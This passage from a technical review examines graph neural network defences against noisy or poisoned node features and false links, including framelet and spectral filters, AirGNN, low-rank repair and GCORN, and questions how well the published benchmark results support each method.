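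Even a perfect cut-off in the middle of the spectrum removes little white noise. On the ring of four papers, suppose λ = 2 maps to ξ = π. Deleting the top band then removes only the alternating pattern and leaves three quarters of the noise energy, whereas one GCN step leaves a third. A false word in paper 1, (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25), so it keeps 75% of its strength in that paper, compared with 33% after the GCN step.

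### The Chebyshev algorithm and the jump

As in UFG, polynomials replace the exact responses so that the network needs no eigenvectors. Yang and colleagues approximate each gₖ by a Chebyshev polynomial Tₖ and consider degree 3 sufficient. To split a signal x, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute T₀(L/2^m)x, the low band, and Tₖ(L/2^m)x for each higher band k.
2. Replace x with the low band and L/2^m with half of it, and repeat step 1 for the next level.
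3. Stop after the last level, and keep its low band and the higher bands from all levels.

To reconstruct the signal, the algorithm works backwards through the levels. At each level, it multiplies every band by its polynomial again and adds the results, which gives the low band of the previous level. All the polynomials at one level use the same powers of L, so splitting a signal takes only three multiplications by L per level. With two levels, splitting and reconstruction each reach six links away, so a single layer can combine features from papers up to 12 links apart, compared with one link in a GCN layer.

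The trouble is that a cubic polynomial cannot jump. For α = 0.1, the standard cubic Chebyshev approximations turn the sharp cut-off into a slope:

| ξ | Exact response after deletion | Cubic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| π/2 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| π | 0 | 0.01 |

The reconstruction is also no longer exact. At π/2 the squares of the three cubics add up to 0.56, so the network loses 44% of a component there even if it deletes nothing. A higher degree would narrow the affected region but not remove the error at the jump, because a Chebyshev series converges to the midpoint of a jump, and the sum at π/2 would approach (1 + α)/2, or 0.55. With α = 0.75 the jump is smaller and the sum at π/2 is 0.98, but that filter barely cuts anything off there.

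The approximation can affect the result more than the filter's design does. On the ring, the two patterns with λ = 1 lie at the cut-off. The exact filter with α = 0.1 passes them fully and leaves 75% of white-noise energy, whereas the cubic version weakens them to about a third and leaves 25%. The cubic version also removes more of the difference between neighbouring papers.

### The test with high-frequency noise

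Yang and colleagues tested the cut-off on Cora by adding noise made only from the F highest-frequency patterns. They compared two strategies on two-layer networks with soft thresholding. Partial cut-off deletes the highest band of the first level, and full cut-off deletes the highest band of every level. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Patterns with noise | Standard deviation | QUFG, partial | UFG, partial | QUFG, full | UFG, full |
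|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 82.2 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 78.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 81.9 | 66.6 | 82.0 | 76.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 82.1 | 52.7 | 82.1 | 71.1 |
| 500 | 5 | 81.5 | 32.1 | 81.6 | 43.5 |
| 500 | 10 | 80.7 | 28.5 | 81.0 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 20 | 80.4 | 26.8 | 80.5 | 29.1 |

QUFG stays within four points of its clean accuracy of 83.9% throughout, while UFG loses up to 57 points. The experimenters put the noise in exactly the frequencies they had built the filter to delete, so the result is not good evidence of general robustness.

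Noise on 500 patterns is harder for UFG than noise on 100, partly because it has five times the energy at the same standard deviation. It also extends to lower frequencies, where deleting UFG's top band leaves more of the noise. This makes a difference even when the energies are similar. UFG with partial cut-off scored 66.6% with a standard deviation of 10 on 100 patterns, which gives an expected noise energy of 10,000 per signal. It scored 32.1% with a standard deviation of 5 on 500 patterns, where the expected energy is 12,500.

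With the entropy family, partial and full cut-off are effectively the same filter in QUFG. Full cut-off also deletes the top bands of the later levels, but those bands are empty except for small leftovers from the polynomial approximation. This is a simpler explanation for the two strategies' similar scores than the one Yang and colleagues give, which is that QUFG separates frequencies cleanly. In UFG, the later high-pass bands contain real components of the signal, so full cut-off leaves only the low-pass band.

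The published settings do not include α for this test. It may have been closer to 0.1, as in the test of dilations. If it was 0.75, the learned multipliers must also have suppressed the middle band, because deletion alone would leave more noise than UFG's deletion does over most of the range above π/2. The position of the cut-off is just as important, because noise in any of the 500 patterns with frequencies below it would have remained. The high scores suggest that the cut-off was low enough to exclude nearly all 500 patterns.

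The comparison also omits a basic alternative, which is to delete the top 500 patterns exactly and train an ordinary network on the result, much as NT and Maehara rebuilt features from low frequencies in 2019. This was feasible because Cora is small enough to compute its eigenvectors, and the experimenters had to compute them anyway to create the noise. Including this test would have shown whether QUFG adds anything beyond the deletion.

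### Random noise on Cora and Citeseer

Random binary poisoning is a fairer test, since nobody chose its frequencies to suit the filter. The table gives QUFG's accuracy at each share of poisoned nodes, with its lead over the GCN and UFG in points:

| | 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, QUFG | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.2 | 62.7 |
| Lead over GCN | +2.4 | +3.8 | +7.2 | +8.2 |
| Lead over UFG | +3.5 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
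| Citeseer, QUFG | 60.9 | 47.4 | 44.9 | 42.4 |
| Lead over GCN | −1.7 | +0.1 | +5.5 | +10.6 |
| Lead over UFG | −0.8 | +6.6 | +18.9 | +18.9 |

QUFG clearly improves on the GCN at the higher noise levels, but it still loses 21 points on Cora and 31 on Citeseer between clean data and the highest level. At 50% noise, it scores below DeepWalk, which uses only the links, on both graphs. On Citeseer, QUFG's accuracy falls by only 2.5 points between the 25% and 50% levels and ends close to DeepWalk's 43.2%. This would make sense if QUFG's predictions already depended mostly on the links at 25% noise.

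QUFG's large lead over UFG on Citeseer is mostly due to UFG's unexplained failure there. QUFG's design might help if α was small, because the high band would then contain almost nothing from the lower half of the spectrum, and training could suppress it without losing much class information. But QUFG also has more multipliers that can fit noise. Yang and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered, and it isn't clear that both networks had equally good settings.

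Their own test of dilations on Cora shows how much the settings matter:

| Noise on Cora | QUFG, dilation 1.1 | UFG, dilation 1.1 | QUFG, dilation 2.5 | UFG, dilation 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% binary | 71.6 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| 30% binary | 67.9 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 61.8 |
| 50% binary | 62.7 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 57.3 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 59.7 | 57.5 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | 59.2 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
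| Gaussian, standard deviation 20 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 51.4 |

At the same dilation, QUFG beats UFG in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. But UFG with the better dilation beats QUFG with the worse one in all six rows. Under Gaussian noise, no network in the table reaches DeepWalk's 67.2%.

At both 15% and 50% binary noise, QUFG's averages in the two experiments match to two decimal places, but the reported standard deviations differ (0.90 and 1.18 at 15%, 2.27 and 2.05 at 50%). The averages probably come from the same runs, in which case some of the standard deviations are wrong. The matching averages also suggest that the main results for Cora used a dilation of 1.1 and α = 0.1.

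### No working defence on PubMed

On PubMed, Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, according to their text. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Clean | Lowest noise | Middle | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.0 | 44.1 | 42.6 | 41.1 |
| UFG | 79.9 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 41.4 |
| QUFG | 80.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 41.5 |
| Spectral CNN | 73.9 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.5 |
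| Chebyshev | 74.4 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 36.8 |

(The clean score for UFG is for its ReLU version.)

Yang and colleagues describe QUFG's performance in this test as superior in nearly all cases, but its largest lead over the GCN is 1.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either model's runs at that noise level. At the lowest noise level, the GCN is slightly ahead. None of the three leading models is a working defence here, since they all lose more than 34 points to the weakest noise and end up only 8 to 11 points above random guessing.

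A frequency cut-off has no special advantage against white noise, because much of the noise lies below the cut-off, mixed with the class information. The GCN already weakens many of the higher frequencies, so it is not surprising that the three scores are nearly equal.

### Clean citation and bibliographic graphs

Without added noise, the choice between framelet families makes little difference on the citation graphs:

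| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFG with ReLU | 83.6 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| QUFG, sigmoid | 83.3 | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| QUFG, entropy | 83.9 | 73.4 | 80.6 |

The entropy version leads UFG by 0.3 to 0.7 points, which is within one standard deviation of its own runs on Cora and PubMed and slightly more than one on Citeseer. Tuning may also explain part of the lead. Yang and colleagues searched α from 0.3 to 0.95 and report the values that gave the highest test accuracy, which were 0.78 for Cora, 0.6 for Citeseer and 0.3 for PubMed. If the clean scores used those values, the filter was chosen partly on the test data. The best value for PubMed was also the lowest they tried, so a smaller one might have done better.

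On DBLP, ACM and IMDB, QUFG processed a separate graph for each meta-path and then combined the results. It took the place of the attention module in HAN, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour and each meta-path. The table gives macro-F1, which counts every class equally, followed by micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each node has one class:

| Model | DBLP | ACM | IMDB |
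|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.8 / 91.7 | 86.8 / 86.8 | 45.7 / 49.8 |
| HAN | 92.2 / 93.1 | 89.4 / 89.2 | 50.0 / 55.7 |
| UFG | 90.6 / 91.8 | 91.5 / 91.4 | 55.0 / 56.8 |
| QUFG | 91.7 / 92.8 | 92.7 / 92.7 | 55.7 / 58.6 |

Yang and colleagues added no noise to these features, so the scores show that QUFG can classify authors, papers and films competitively on clean data, but provide no evidence of robustness. HAN still did better on DBLP, where almost all the models scored above 90%. The GCN and HAN scores come from the original HAN experiments, and Yang and colleagues ran only the two framelet networks themselves.

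### Successors

Later networks kept the general construction but moved away from a fixed, sharp cut-off. Shao and colleagues used the same condition on the squared responses in 2022, but chose a different family of responses, called linear, for all their experiments. They then smoothed the reconstructed features by minimising

S_p(F) + μ‖F − Φᵀ(θ ⊙ ΦX)‖².

S_p is the penalty on differences between neighbours, with adjustable power p, and μ sets how closely the result F must follow the framelet output.

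They tested binary noise at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on Cora and on Chameleon, a graph with weak homophily (0.25 by their measure). They write that a version with p = 1.5 performed best on both. As the noise increased, accuracy stayed relatively stable on Cora with p = 1.5 and p = 2, while on Chameleon it was most stable with p = 2.5. The best penalty therefore depends on the graph as well as the noise.

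The results are hard to compare with QUFG's. Shao and colleagues trained on 20% of Cora's papers, about four times as many as in the standard split, and show accuracy under noise only as curves. Their baselines include UFG but not QUFG with sigmoid or entropy responses. They also switch the names of two variants between the definitions and the discussion of noise, so it is unclear whether the best-performing variant smooths each band separately or the complete reconstruction.

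With the learned bands of Luo and colleagues, the user does not need to know in advance which frequencies contain the noise. But if the features are poisoned and labels are scarce, the network, like a Chebyshev network, may keep a noisy band that happens to fit the training papers.

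## Other spectral filters, and whether their results carry over to features

Yang and colleagues designed QUFG's cut-off for noise in the features. Most other spectral defences come from research on attacks that add or delete links but leave the features unchanged. Of five such filters published between 2021 and 2026, their designers tested only two on randomly flipped features and reported conflicting results.

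### Changing the links and changing the signal

A spectral filter computes y = U g(Λ) Uᵀ x. A feature attack replaces x with x + e but does not change U or Λ, so the output changes by exactly U g(Λ) Uᵀ e.

An edge attack leaves x unchanged but alters the patterns in U and the frequencies in Λ, so it affects every feature at once. For example, deleting the link between papers 4 and 1 turns the ring of four papers into a chain and changes the graph frequencies from 0, 1, 1 and 2 to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The word in papers 1 and 2 had no energy at frequency 2 on the ring, but on the chain it has 1.4% of its energy there, although it still appears in the same two papers.

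The two attacks also test different properties of a filter. For a quadratic response g(λ) = a₀ + a₁λ + a₂λ², Yan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks*, proved that if an edge attack changes L by a matrix of size ε (its spectral norm), the output changes by at most

ε(|a₁| + 4|a₂| + |a₂|ε) ‖x‖.

The constant a₀ does not appear in this bound, so the bound depends on how g varies with frequency. A feature error e, by contrast, changes the output by at most max|g| · ‖e‖, which depends on how large g is. For example, the response g = 1 does not use the links, so edge attacks cannot change its output, but it removes no feature noise.

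Relying on a node's own features is a good defence against false links. *EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the ACM dataset after Metattack, a poisoning attack that chooses link changes to lower overall accuracy. At a perturbation rate of 20%, a GCN scored 68.3%, while a network that used only the features scored 85.7%. If the features were corrupted instead of the links, the features-only network would have no other information to use.

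### Filters built around the low frequencies

Earlier defences against edge attacks kept the low frequencies because the high ones seemed to move more when links changed. In 2021, Chang, Rong and colleagues, in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, argued that this is only partly true. Rewritten for graph frequencies, the approximation they start from says that adding a link between nodes i and j changes a frequency λ by about

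(uᵢ − uⱼ)² − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²),

where u holds the pattern's values, scaled for degree. For a low frequency the second term is small. The frequency then hardly moves if the two nodes have similar values, but it can move a lot if the attacker links nodes at opposite ends of the pattern. Chang and colleagues derived a "robust interval" within which a low frequency moves less than any high one. They assume patterns with no negative entries, which is impossible on a connected graph of several nodes, so the theorem is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.

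The interval depends on which links the attacker changes, so a defender cannot compute it in advance. The paper's method, GCN-LFR, learns a filter instead. It trains an ordinary GCN alongside a second network that shares its weights W. The second network multiplies each of the k lowest-frequency patterns by its own learned number, fᵢ for pattern i, and removes the rest. Each training step updates one of the two networks, chosen at random. After training, the GCN alone makes predictions, so the low-pass filter affects them only through the shared weights.

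Khan, Ben Hamza and Youssef (2025), in *Fixed-Point Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, started from the response

g(λ) = 1 / ((1 + s)λ − sλ²),

with s between 0 and 1. It falls steadily across the whole spectrum only if s is at most 1/3. At s = 0.2, their setting, it is 1 at frequency 1 and 0.63 at frequency 2. Applying it means solving ((1 + s)L − sL²)H = X. With Aₙ = I − L, the equation becomes

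H = [(1 − s)Aₙ + sAₙ²]H + X,

and fixed-point iteration inserts a guess for H on the right, computes a new H, and repeats. The iteration has no solution to converge to if X has any energy at frequency 0, where g is infinite. Fix-GCN avoids the problem by stopping after two steps, one per layer:

H′ = σ([(1 − s)Aₙ + sAₙ²]HW + XW̃).

The bracket has the response (1 − λ)(1 − sλ), which is quite different from g. The term XW̃, a residual connection, adds the original features again in each layer with their own learned weights W̃.

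### Keeping the middle, or keeping both ends

Huang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks*, chose the response λ(2 − λ), which is 1 at frequency 1 and 0 at frequencies 0 and 2. They had found that Metattack moved the frequencies near 1 least in Cora and Citeseer. They also argued that this filter, which equals I − Aₙ², draws on neighbours two links away, which are harder for an attacker to manipulate.

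According to their theorem, middle frequencies shift less on average, but upward and downward shifts cancel in that average. When the ring becomes a chain, the two middle frequencies move by 0.5 in opposite directions, while 0 and 2 do not change. Adding a link between papers 1 and 3 to the ring fits the claim better. The frequencies become 0, 1, 1.33 and 1.67, so the highest moves by 0.33 and the middle ones by 0.17 on average.

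The filter they actually used, Mid-GCN, has an adjustable setting α and the response

(λ + α − 1)(2 − λ).

The Cora experiments use α = 0.5. The response is then −1 at frequency 0, crosses zero at 0.5, and never exceeds 0.56 at higher frequencies. This version therefore passes the lowest frequency most strongly, so it is not a mid-pass filter despite its name. The sign at that frequency is reversed, but the learned weights can undo this.

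EvenNet does the opposite of the basic mid-pass filter. It uses only even powers of Aₙ, which gives the response

g(λ) = w₀ + w₁(1 − λ)² + w₂(1 − λ)⁴ + …

with learned coefficients w. Lei and colleagues justify this with the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. With two classes and homophily h, a node two links away shares the starting node's class with probability h² + (1 − h)². This is 0.68 whether h is 0.8 or 0.2, and never below one half. Edge attacks on citation graphs mostly add links between classes, which changes h but has less effect on the two-link probability.

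The basic mid-pass filter, λ(2 − λ), equals 1 − (1 − λ)², so it removes exactly what EvenNet's simplest filter, (1 − λ)², keeps. Yet with a Metattack rate of 20% on Cora, Mid-GCN scored 76.6% and EvenNet 77.7%, each at least 14 points above the GCN in its own study. The two models are less opposed in practice because Mid-GCN's setting of α = 0.5 restores the lowest frequency. Even so, good results against false links are poor evidence that any particular frequency band is safe.

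### Several quadratic filters at once

Yan and colleagues' network, DCQ-GNN, combines four channels. With t = λ/c, where the learned number c lies between 1 and 2, and β a learned scale, their responses are:

- low-pass: β(1 − t)² or β(1 − t²)
- high-pass: βt² or β(2t − t²)
- mid-pass: 4βt(1 − t)
- all-pass: 1

The first two channels use either the first formula, whose curve is convex, or the second, whose curve is concave, chosen by a search on validation data. A gate then gives each node its own mixture of the four channels. The aim is a response that falls more steeply than a straight line, without using a high-degree polynomial. At c = 1, the convex "low-pass" response rises again and passes frequency 2 as strongly as frequency 0, so c needs to be set with care.

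Yan and colleagues also argue that the concave filter I − Aₙ² cancels the effect of a false link, because the two-link term subtracts what the attacker's node has added. But this filter has no one-link term, so there is nothing to cancel, and the subtraction itself brings in the attacker's features with a minus sign. DCQ-GNN was still more robust to false links than a GCN in tests. On WikiCS, an attack that removes links within classes and adds links between them lowered DCQ-GNN from 85.5% to 77.6% at the 10% level, and a GCN from 82.0% to 60.6%.

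### What happened when the features were corrupt

The ring shows how much feature noise each response would let through. The last column is the share of white-noise energy that remains:

| Filter | Frequency 0 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 33% |
| Mid-GCN, α = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Mid-GCN, α = 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 38% |
| EvenNet, (1 − λ)² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
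| Fix-GCN without residual, s = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 34% |
| Convex low-pass, c = 2, β = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 28% |
| Concave low-pass, c = 2, β = 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 53% |
| All-pass or residual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Only the convex low-pass filter removes more noise than the GCN, and it also weakens differences between neighbours more. The table omits GCN-LFR because its predictions come from an ordinary GCN.

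Chang and colleagues did not test corrupted features and list feature attacks as future work. Their method might still help against poisoning, because the shared weights must also fit features without high frequencies, and the patterns are reliable when the links are intact. Yan and colleagues' robustness tests changed only links. The all-pass channel in DCQ-GNN lets a node rely on its own features when its links are unreliable, which is the wrong response if the features are corrupted.

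Lei and colleagues did not corrupt the features of existing nodes either, but they tested attacks that insert new nodes with invented features. For example, when attacks added 60 papers to a version of Cora, EvenNet's accuracy was between 75.3% and 77.2%. These attacks combine false features with false links, and Lei and colleagues left defences against feature perturbations to later work. EvenNet would be a poor choice against the high-frequency noise that QUFG removes, because EvenNet passes frequencies near 2 as strongly as those near 0.

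Huang and colleagues flipped random 0/1 features on Cora and Citeseer, and report that Mid-GCN performed well with and without row normalisation. They show the accuracies only as curves, but the text gives the effect of normalisation on other models. At 70 perturbations on Cora, normalisation lowered the accuracy of a GCN by 10% and of two edge-cleaning defences, Pro-GNN and GCN-Jaccard, by 21% and 38%. If the count is per node, 70 flips change about 5% of each node's features.

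Khan and colleagues ran a similar test on the same two graphs and found that Mid-GCN's accuracy dropped significantly at higher flip rates. Fix-GCN beat every other model at every rate, though this result is again plotted as curves without numerical values. The two accounts of Mid-GCN may differ because of normalisation, which Huang and colleagues found helpful but Khan and colleagues do not discuss. Neither result is precise enough to compare with the scores for UFG and QUFG.

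The explanation for Fix-GCN's success is also doubtful. Khan and colleagues credit the residual connection, which preserves the initial features. But in a poisoned graph those features are already corrupt, and the residual passes their errors at every frequency. It might instead help by letting training give a paper's own words less weight than its neighbours' words. Running Fix-GCN without the residual on the same flipped features would test this.

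### Graphs with little homophily

Lei and colleagues proved a formula that shows how weak homophily must be before class information no longer lies mainly at low frequencies. For two classes on a graph where all degrees are equal, it implies that the average frequency of the labels, weighted by energy, is

2(1 − h).

The labels' average frequency is 0.4 at h = 0.8 and 1.8 at h = 0.1. White noise always has an average frequency of 1, so below h = 0.5 the labels have a higher average frequency than the noise.

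On the ring, suppose papers 1 and 3 belong to one class and papers 2 and 4 to the other, so that every link joins different classes. A word that appears only in the first class has feature values (1, 0, 1, 0). The GCN turns these into (1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3), which shrinks the difference between the classes to a third and reverses it. The energy of that difference falls to a ninth, while a third of the noise energy remains. Deleting frequency 2 would leave all four papers with the same value.

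Lei and colleagues measured the effect on artificial graphs of 3,000 nodes in two classes. The features contained a weak class signal and Gaussian noise. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Trained and tested at h = 0.92 | Trained and tested at h = 0.08 | Trained at 0.92, tested at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 57.9 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| GCN | 75.2 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| GPRGNN | 95.9 | 96.0 | 53.5 |
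| EvenNet | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

GPRGNN learns the coefficients of its polynomial filter without restriction. It reaches 96.0% at h = 0.08, so the links were just as informative there, and the GCN lost accuracy because its filter kept the wrong frequencies. EvenNet's large advantage is in the last column, where homophily changes between training and use. Such a change can result from false links but not from false words. In the first two columns, which are closer to a feature attack, EvenNet does slightly worse than GPRGNN.

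Real graphs show the same dependence on homophily. When Yan and colleagues removed the high-pass channel from DCQ-GNN, accuracy on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages with little homophily, fell from 52.3% to 46.0%. On Computers, a homophilous graph of Amazon products, accuracy rose slightly.

### Choosing a filter

A filter should cut only the frequencies where noise outweighs useful signal. Suppose the clean features have expected energy S in some pattern and the noise has N. Multiplying that component by g leaves an expected squared error of

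(1 − g)²S + g²N,

which is smallest at g = S/(S + N). Where S is much larger than N, the filter should change almost nothing, and where S is much smaller, it should remove almost everything. If S/N is the same at every frequency, the best g is a constant, which does no more than rescale the features.

For the word that appears in papers 1 and 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, this rule gives responses of 0.8, 0.67 and 0 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. Its expected error is 0.53, compared with 0.78 for one GCN step.

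Applying the rule starts with measuring the clean features, for instance from an older copy of the database. The ratio xᵀLx/xᵀx gives a feature's average frequency without any eigenvectors, and a few polynomial band filters show how its energy is distributed. These measurements should exclude frequency 0, where a common word has much of its energy whichever class it belongs to. Energy doesn't measure class information, so it also helps to train a small classifier on each band, much as NT and Maehara did with the lowest frequencies.

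The next step is to estimate the noise in the same bands. Gaussian noise and random flips are nearly flat across the spectrum, so a low-pass filter suits them on Cora but not on a graph like Squirrel. For a masked word column, the signal-to-noise ratio is the same at every frequency, so there is no noisier band for a filter to remove. An attacker who knows the filter can add noise that doesn't match any measured profile.

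## Defences that change the neighbours, the weights or the training

A spectral filter works best when the defender knows which frequencies hold the noise. Other defences work without that knowledge by changing how much a node relies on its neighbours, limiting how far the learned weights can amplify an error, or adding noise during training. Their designers reported large gains against corrupted features in the early 2020s, but a 2025 comparison reversed some of the rankings.

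### A separate residual weight for each node

A residual connection adds a node's original features back after each averaging step. In *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* (2021), Liu, Ding and colleagues tested what this does when some features are useless. They replaced the features of 10% of the nodes with Gaussian noise and scored noisy and normal nodes separately.

Without a residual connection, extra averaging steps greatly improved accuracy on noisy nodes, up to a point, but soon lowered accuracy on normal nodes by blurring their correct features. With a residual, more steps generally helped normal nodes but did little for noisy ones, because each step added their noise back in.

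A single residual weight for the whole graph therefore has to favour one group or the other. AirGNN, the network that Liu and colleagues proposed, sets the weight for each node. An ordinary two-layer network first processes each node's features without using the links. If X_in is its output, AirGNN looks for the X that minimises

λ Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − (X_in)ᵢ‖ + (1 − λ) tr(Xᵀ(I − Â)X).

The first term keeps each node near its own input. Like the framelet penalty in DoT, it is not squared, so it allows a few large departures, such as those at badly corrupted nodes. The second term penalises differences between neighbours, as in the denoising problem behind the GCN.

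With the recommended step size, each iteration does three things:

1. Average over neighbours: Y = ÂX.
2. Compute βᵢ = max(1 − t/‖Yᵢ − (X_in)ᵢ‖, 0) for each node, where t = λ/(2(1 − λ)).
3. Set Xᵢ = (1 − βᵢ)(X_in)ᵢ + βᵢYᵢ.

The residual weight is 1 − βᵢ. A node whose input lies within distance t of the average keeps its input. For any other node, the result lies exactly t away from the average, so the node's features can shift the result by at most t, however corrupt they are.

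Suppose a feature should be 1 for every paper in the ring of four, but paper 1 has the value 10. With λ = 0.5, AirGNN's solution is (1.75, 1, 1, 1). The squared version with c = 1 gives (6.25, 2.5, 1.75, 2.5). If the false value were 100, AirGNN's solution would not change, but the squared version's errors would be eleven times as large.

But AirGNN, like framelet thresholding, cannot distinguish a false value from a real one, so it would also remove a genuine difference at paper 1.

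### What AirGNN gains

The *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* compares AirGNN with APPNP, which has a fixed residual, and with a version of APPNP that has none. The noise was added to test papers after training, so this is an evasion test. Accuracies on Cora, in per cent, were:

| Noisy papers | Group scored | APPNP | APPNP without residual | AirGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
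| 5% | Noisy | 16.7 | 46.9 | 47.4 |
| 5% | Normal | 77.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 15% | Noisy | 17.0 | 42.7 | 40.5 |
| 15% | Normal | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| 30% | Noisy | 17.8 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| 30% | Normal | 53.0 | 49.7 | 52.7 |

With its residual, APPNP does little better than random guessing on noisy papers. Removing the residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, and AirGNN beats this version on noisy papers only at the lowest noise level. On normal papers, AirGNN is two or three points better. Noisy neighbours still keep its accuracy on those papers below the 83.9% it scores when all features are clean.

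The residual weights on Cora averaged 0.002 for noisy papers and 0.076 for normal ones, so even a normal paper's final representation comes mostly from the neighbourhood average. On Citeseer, normal papers kept more of their own input, with an average weight of 0.193.

Liu and colleagues chose λ on clean data, and on several larger graphs AirGNN's accuracy fell quickly when many nodes were noisy. Choosing λ again on noisy validation nodes largely solved this on a co-author network, but that requires labelled noisy nodes. In their description of the *AirGNN* code, Liu, Ding and colleagues state that the model also works well against poisoning, but the experiments in the paper add the corruption only after training.

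### Repairing the feature table first

If the defender knows which rows are corrupt, there is no need to smooth the others. The defender can hold the clean rows fixed and choose the corrupt ones to minimise tr(FᵀLF), which leads to the linear system

L_cc F_c = −L_ck F_k.

F_c contains the corrupt rows and F_k the clean ones. L_cc is the part of L that connects corrupt nodes to one another, and L_ck the part that connects them to clean nodes. In the ring example, the method replaces the 10 with the average of papers 2 and 4, which is 1, the correct value. It needs at least one clean node in each connected part of the graph.

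Finding the corrupt rows is harder. AirGNN's β can serve as a warning score. On Cora, it averaged 0.998 for noisy papers and 0.924 for normal ones, but these averages do not show how many normal papers a cut-off would wrongly flag.

Low-rank approximation is an alternative that takes little compute and uses neither the links nor a list of corrupt rows. The singular value decomposition writes the feature table as a sum of patterns, each of which combines a group of papers with a group of words. A pattern's singular value measures its strength, and the defender keeps only the r strongest patterns. Topics tend to produce strong patterns because many papers share the same words, while independent errors spread over all the patterns.

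Random matrix theory gives a rough limit on what this method can recover. In a table of n papers and m words with independent noise of standard deviation s, a pattern stands out from the noise only if its singular value exceeds about s(nm)^(1/4). For Cora with 5% of entries flipped, that threshold is 9.7. An average word occurs in 34 papers and has a singular value of √34 = 5.8 on its own, so the method can't recover it. A topic in which 25 papers share the same five words has a singular value of √125 = 11.2, or 10.1 after the flips shrink the signal by a tenth, so the method can recover it.

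If 50 patterns have singular values well above the noise, a low-rank approximation that keeps only those patterns leaves about 5% of the noise energy. But an attacker who coordinates the corruption by adding the same 20 words to 50 papers creates a pattern with a singular value of about 32, which the approximation would keep.

Abbahaddou and colleagues did not test this on features in 2024, but they did test GNN-SVD, which applies a low-rank approximation to the links. When they corrupted both links and features on Cora, GNN-SVD scored 65.9% and an undefended GCN 76.7%. (The noise level in that test is hard to interpret. They report ψ = 5.0, yet the same kind of noise at ψ = 1.0 reduced the GCN to 41.7% with the links intact.)

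### Limiting how far the weights stretch an error

GCORN, the main proposal of Abbahaddou and colleagues, changes the weight matrices and keeps the averaging the same. It starts from a definition of expected robustness. When the features change by a random amount of size at most ε, the model's vulnerability is the probability that its output moves by more than a chosen distance σ. The model is robust at level γ if this probability is at most γ.

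For a GCN with L layers, they derived the bound

γ = (ε/σ) · ŵ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

Here ŵ is the largest total weight that any node gives to all the nodes it averages over. On the ring it is 1. For a survey article linked to 99 papers that have no other links, it is about 4.1 after two rounds of averaging. (The theorem counts walks of length L − 1, but L rounds of averaging involve walks of length L.)

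The proof first shows that no permitted change can move the output by more than ε · ŵ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖. It then applies Markov's inequality, which bounds a probability by an average divided by σ, but this adds nothing to the first step. If γ is below 1, the first step already rules out any movement larger than σ, so the vulnerability is zero. If γ is 1 or more, the bound is trivially true, since no probability exceeds 1.

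A small bound also does not guarantee stable predictions. Halving all the weights in the last layer halves the bound but does not change any node's highest-scoring class. If GCORN works, it is probably because its weights scale all directions more evenly, not because they are small.

GCORN makes each weight matrix nearly orthonormal, so that it rotates its input without stretching it. During every forward pass in training, it first divides W by its largest singular value. It then repeats

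W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Over four steps, for example, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999, and a value of 1 stays the same. The steps are differentiable, so gradients can pass through them during training. A more accurate version adds higher powers of I − WᵀW. On Cora, the third-order version raised GCORN's accuracy under mild Gaussian noise from 77.1% to 78.6%, but training took 10.9 seconds instead of 4.8.

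The method matches the theory only loosely. Orthonormal weights have a spectral norm of 1, but the theorem uses norms based on sums of absolute values. In a row of 16 weights, that sum can still reach 4.

### Noise, similarity and variance

NoisyGNN adds Gaussian noise to a hidden layer, so the network has to learn to classify nodes from slightly disturbed representations. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, add it only to certain layers because earlier work had found that noise in every layer can ruin accuracy on new data. For a two-layer GCN under a link attack of size ε, they proved a bound of

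2(‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖X‖ ε)² / β,

where β sets the variance of the noise. The bound limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the randomised output moves.

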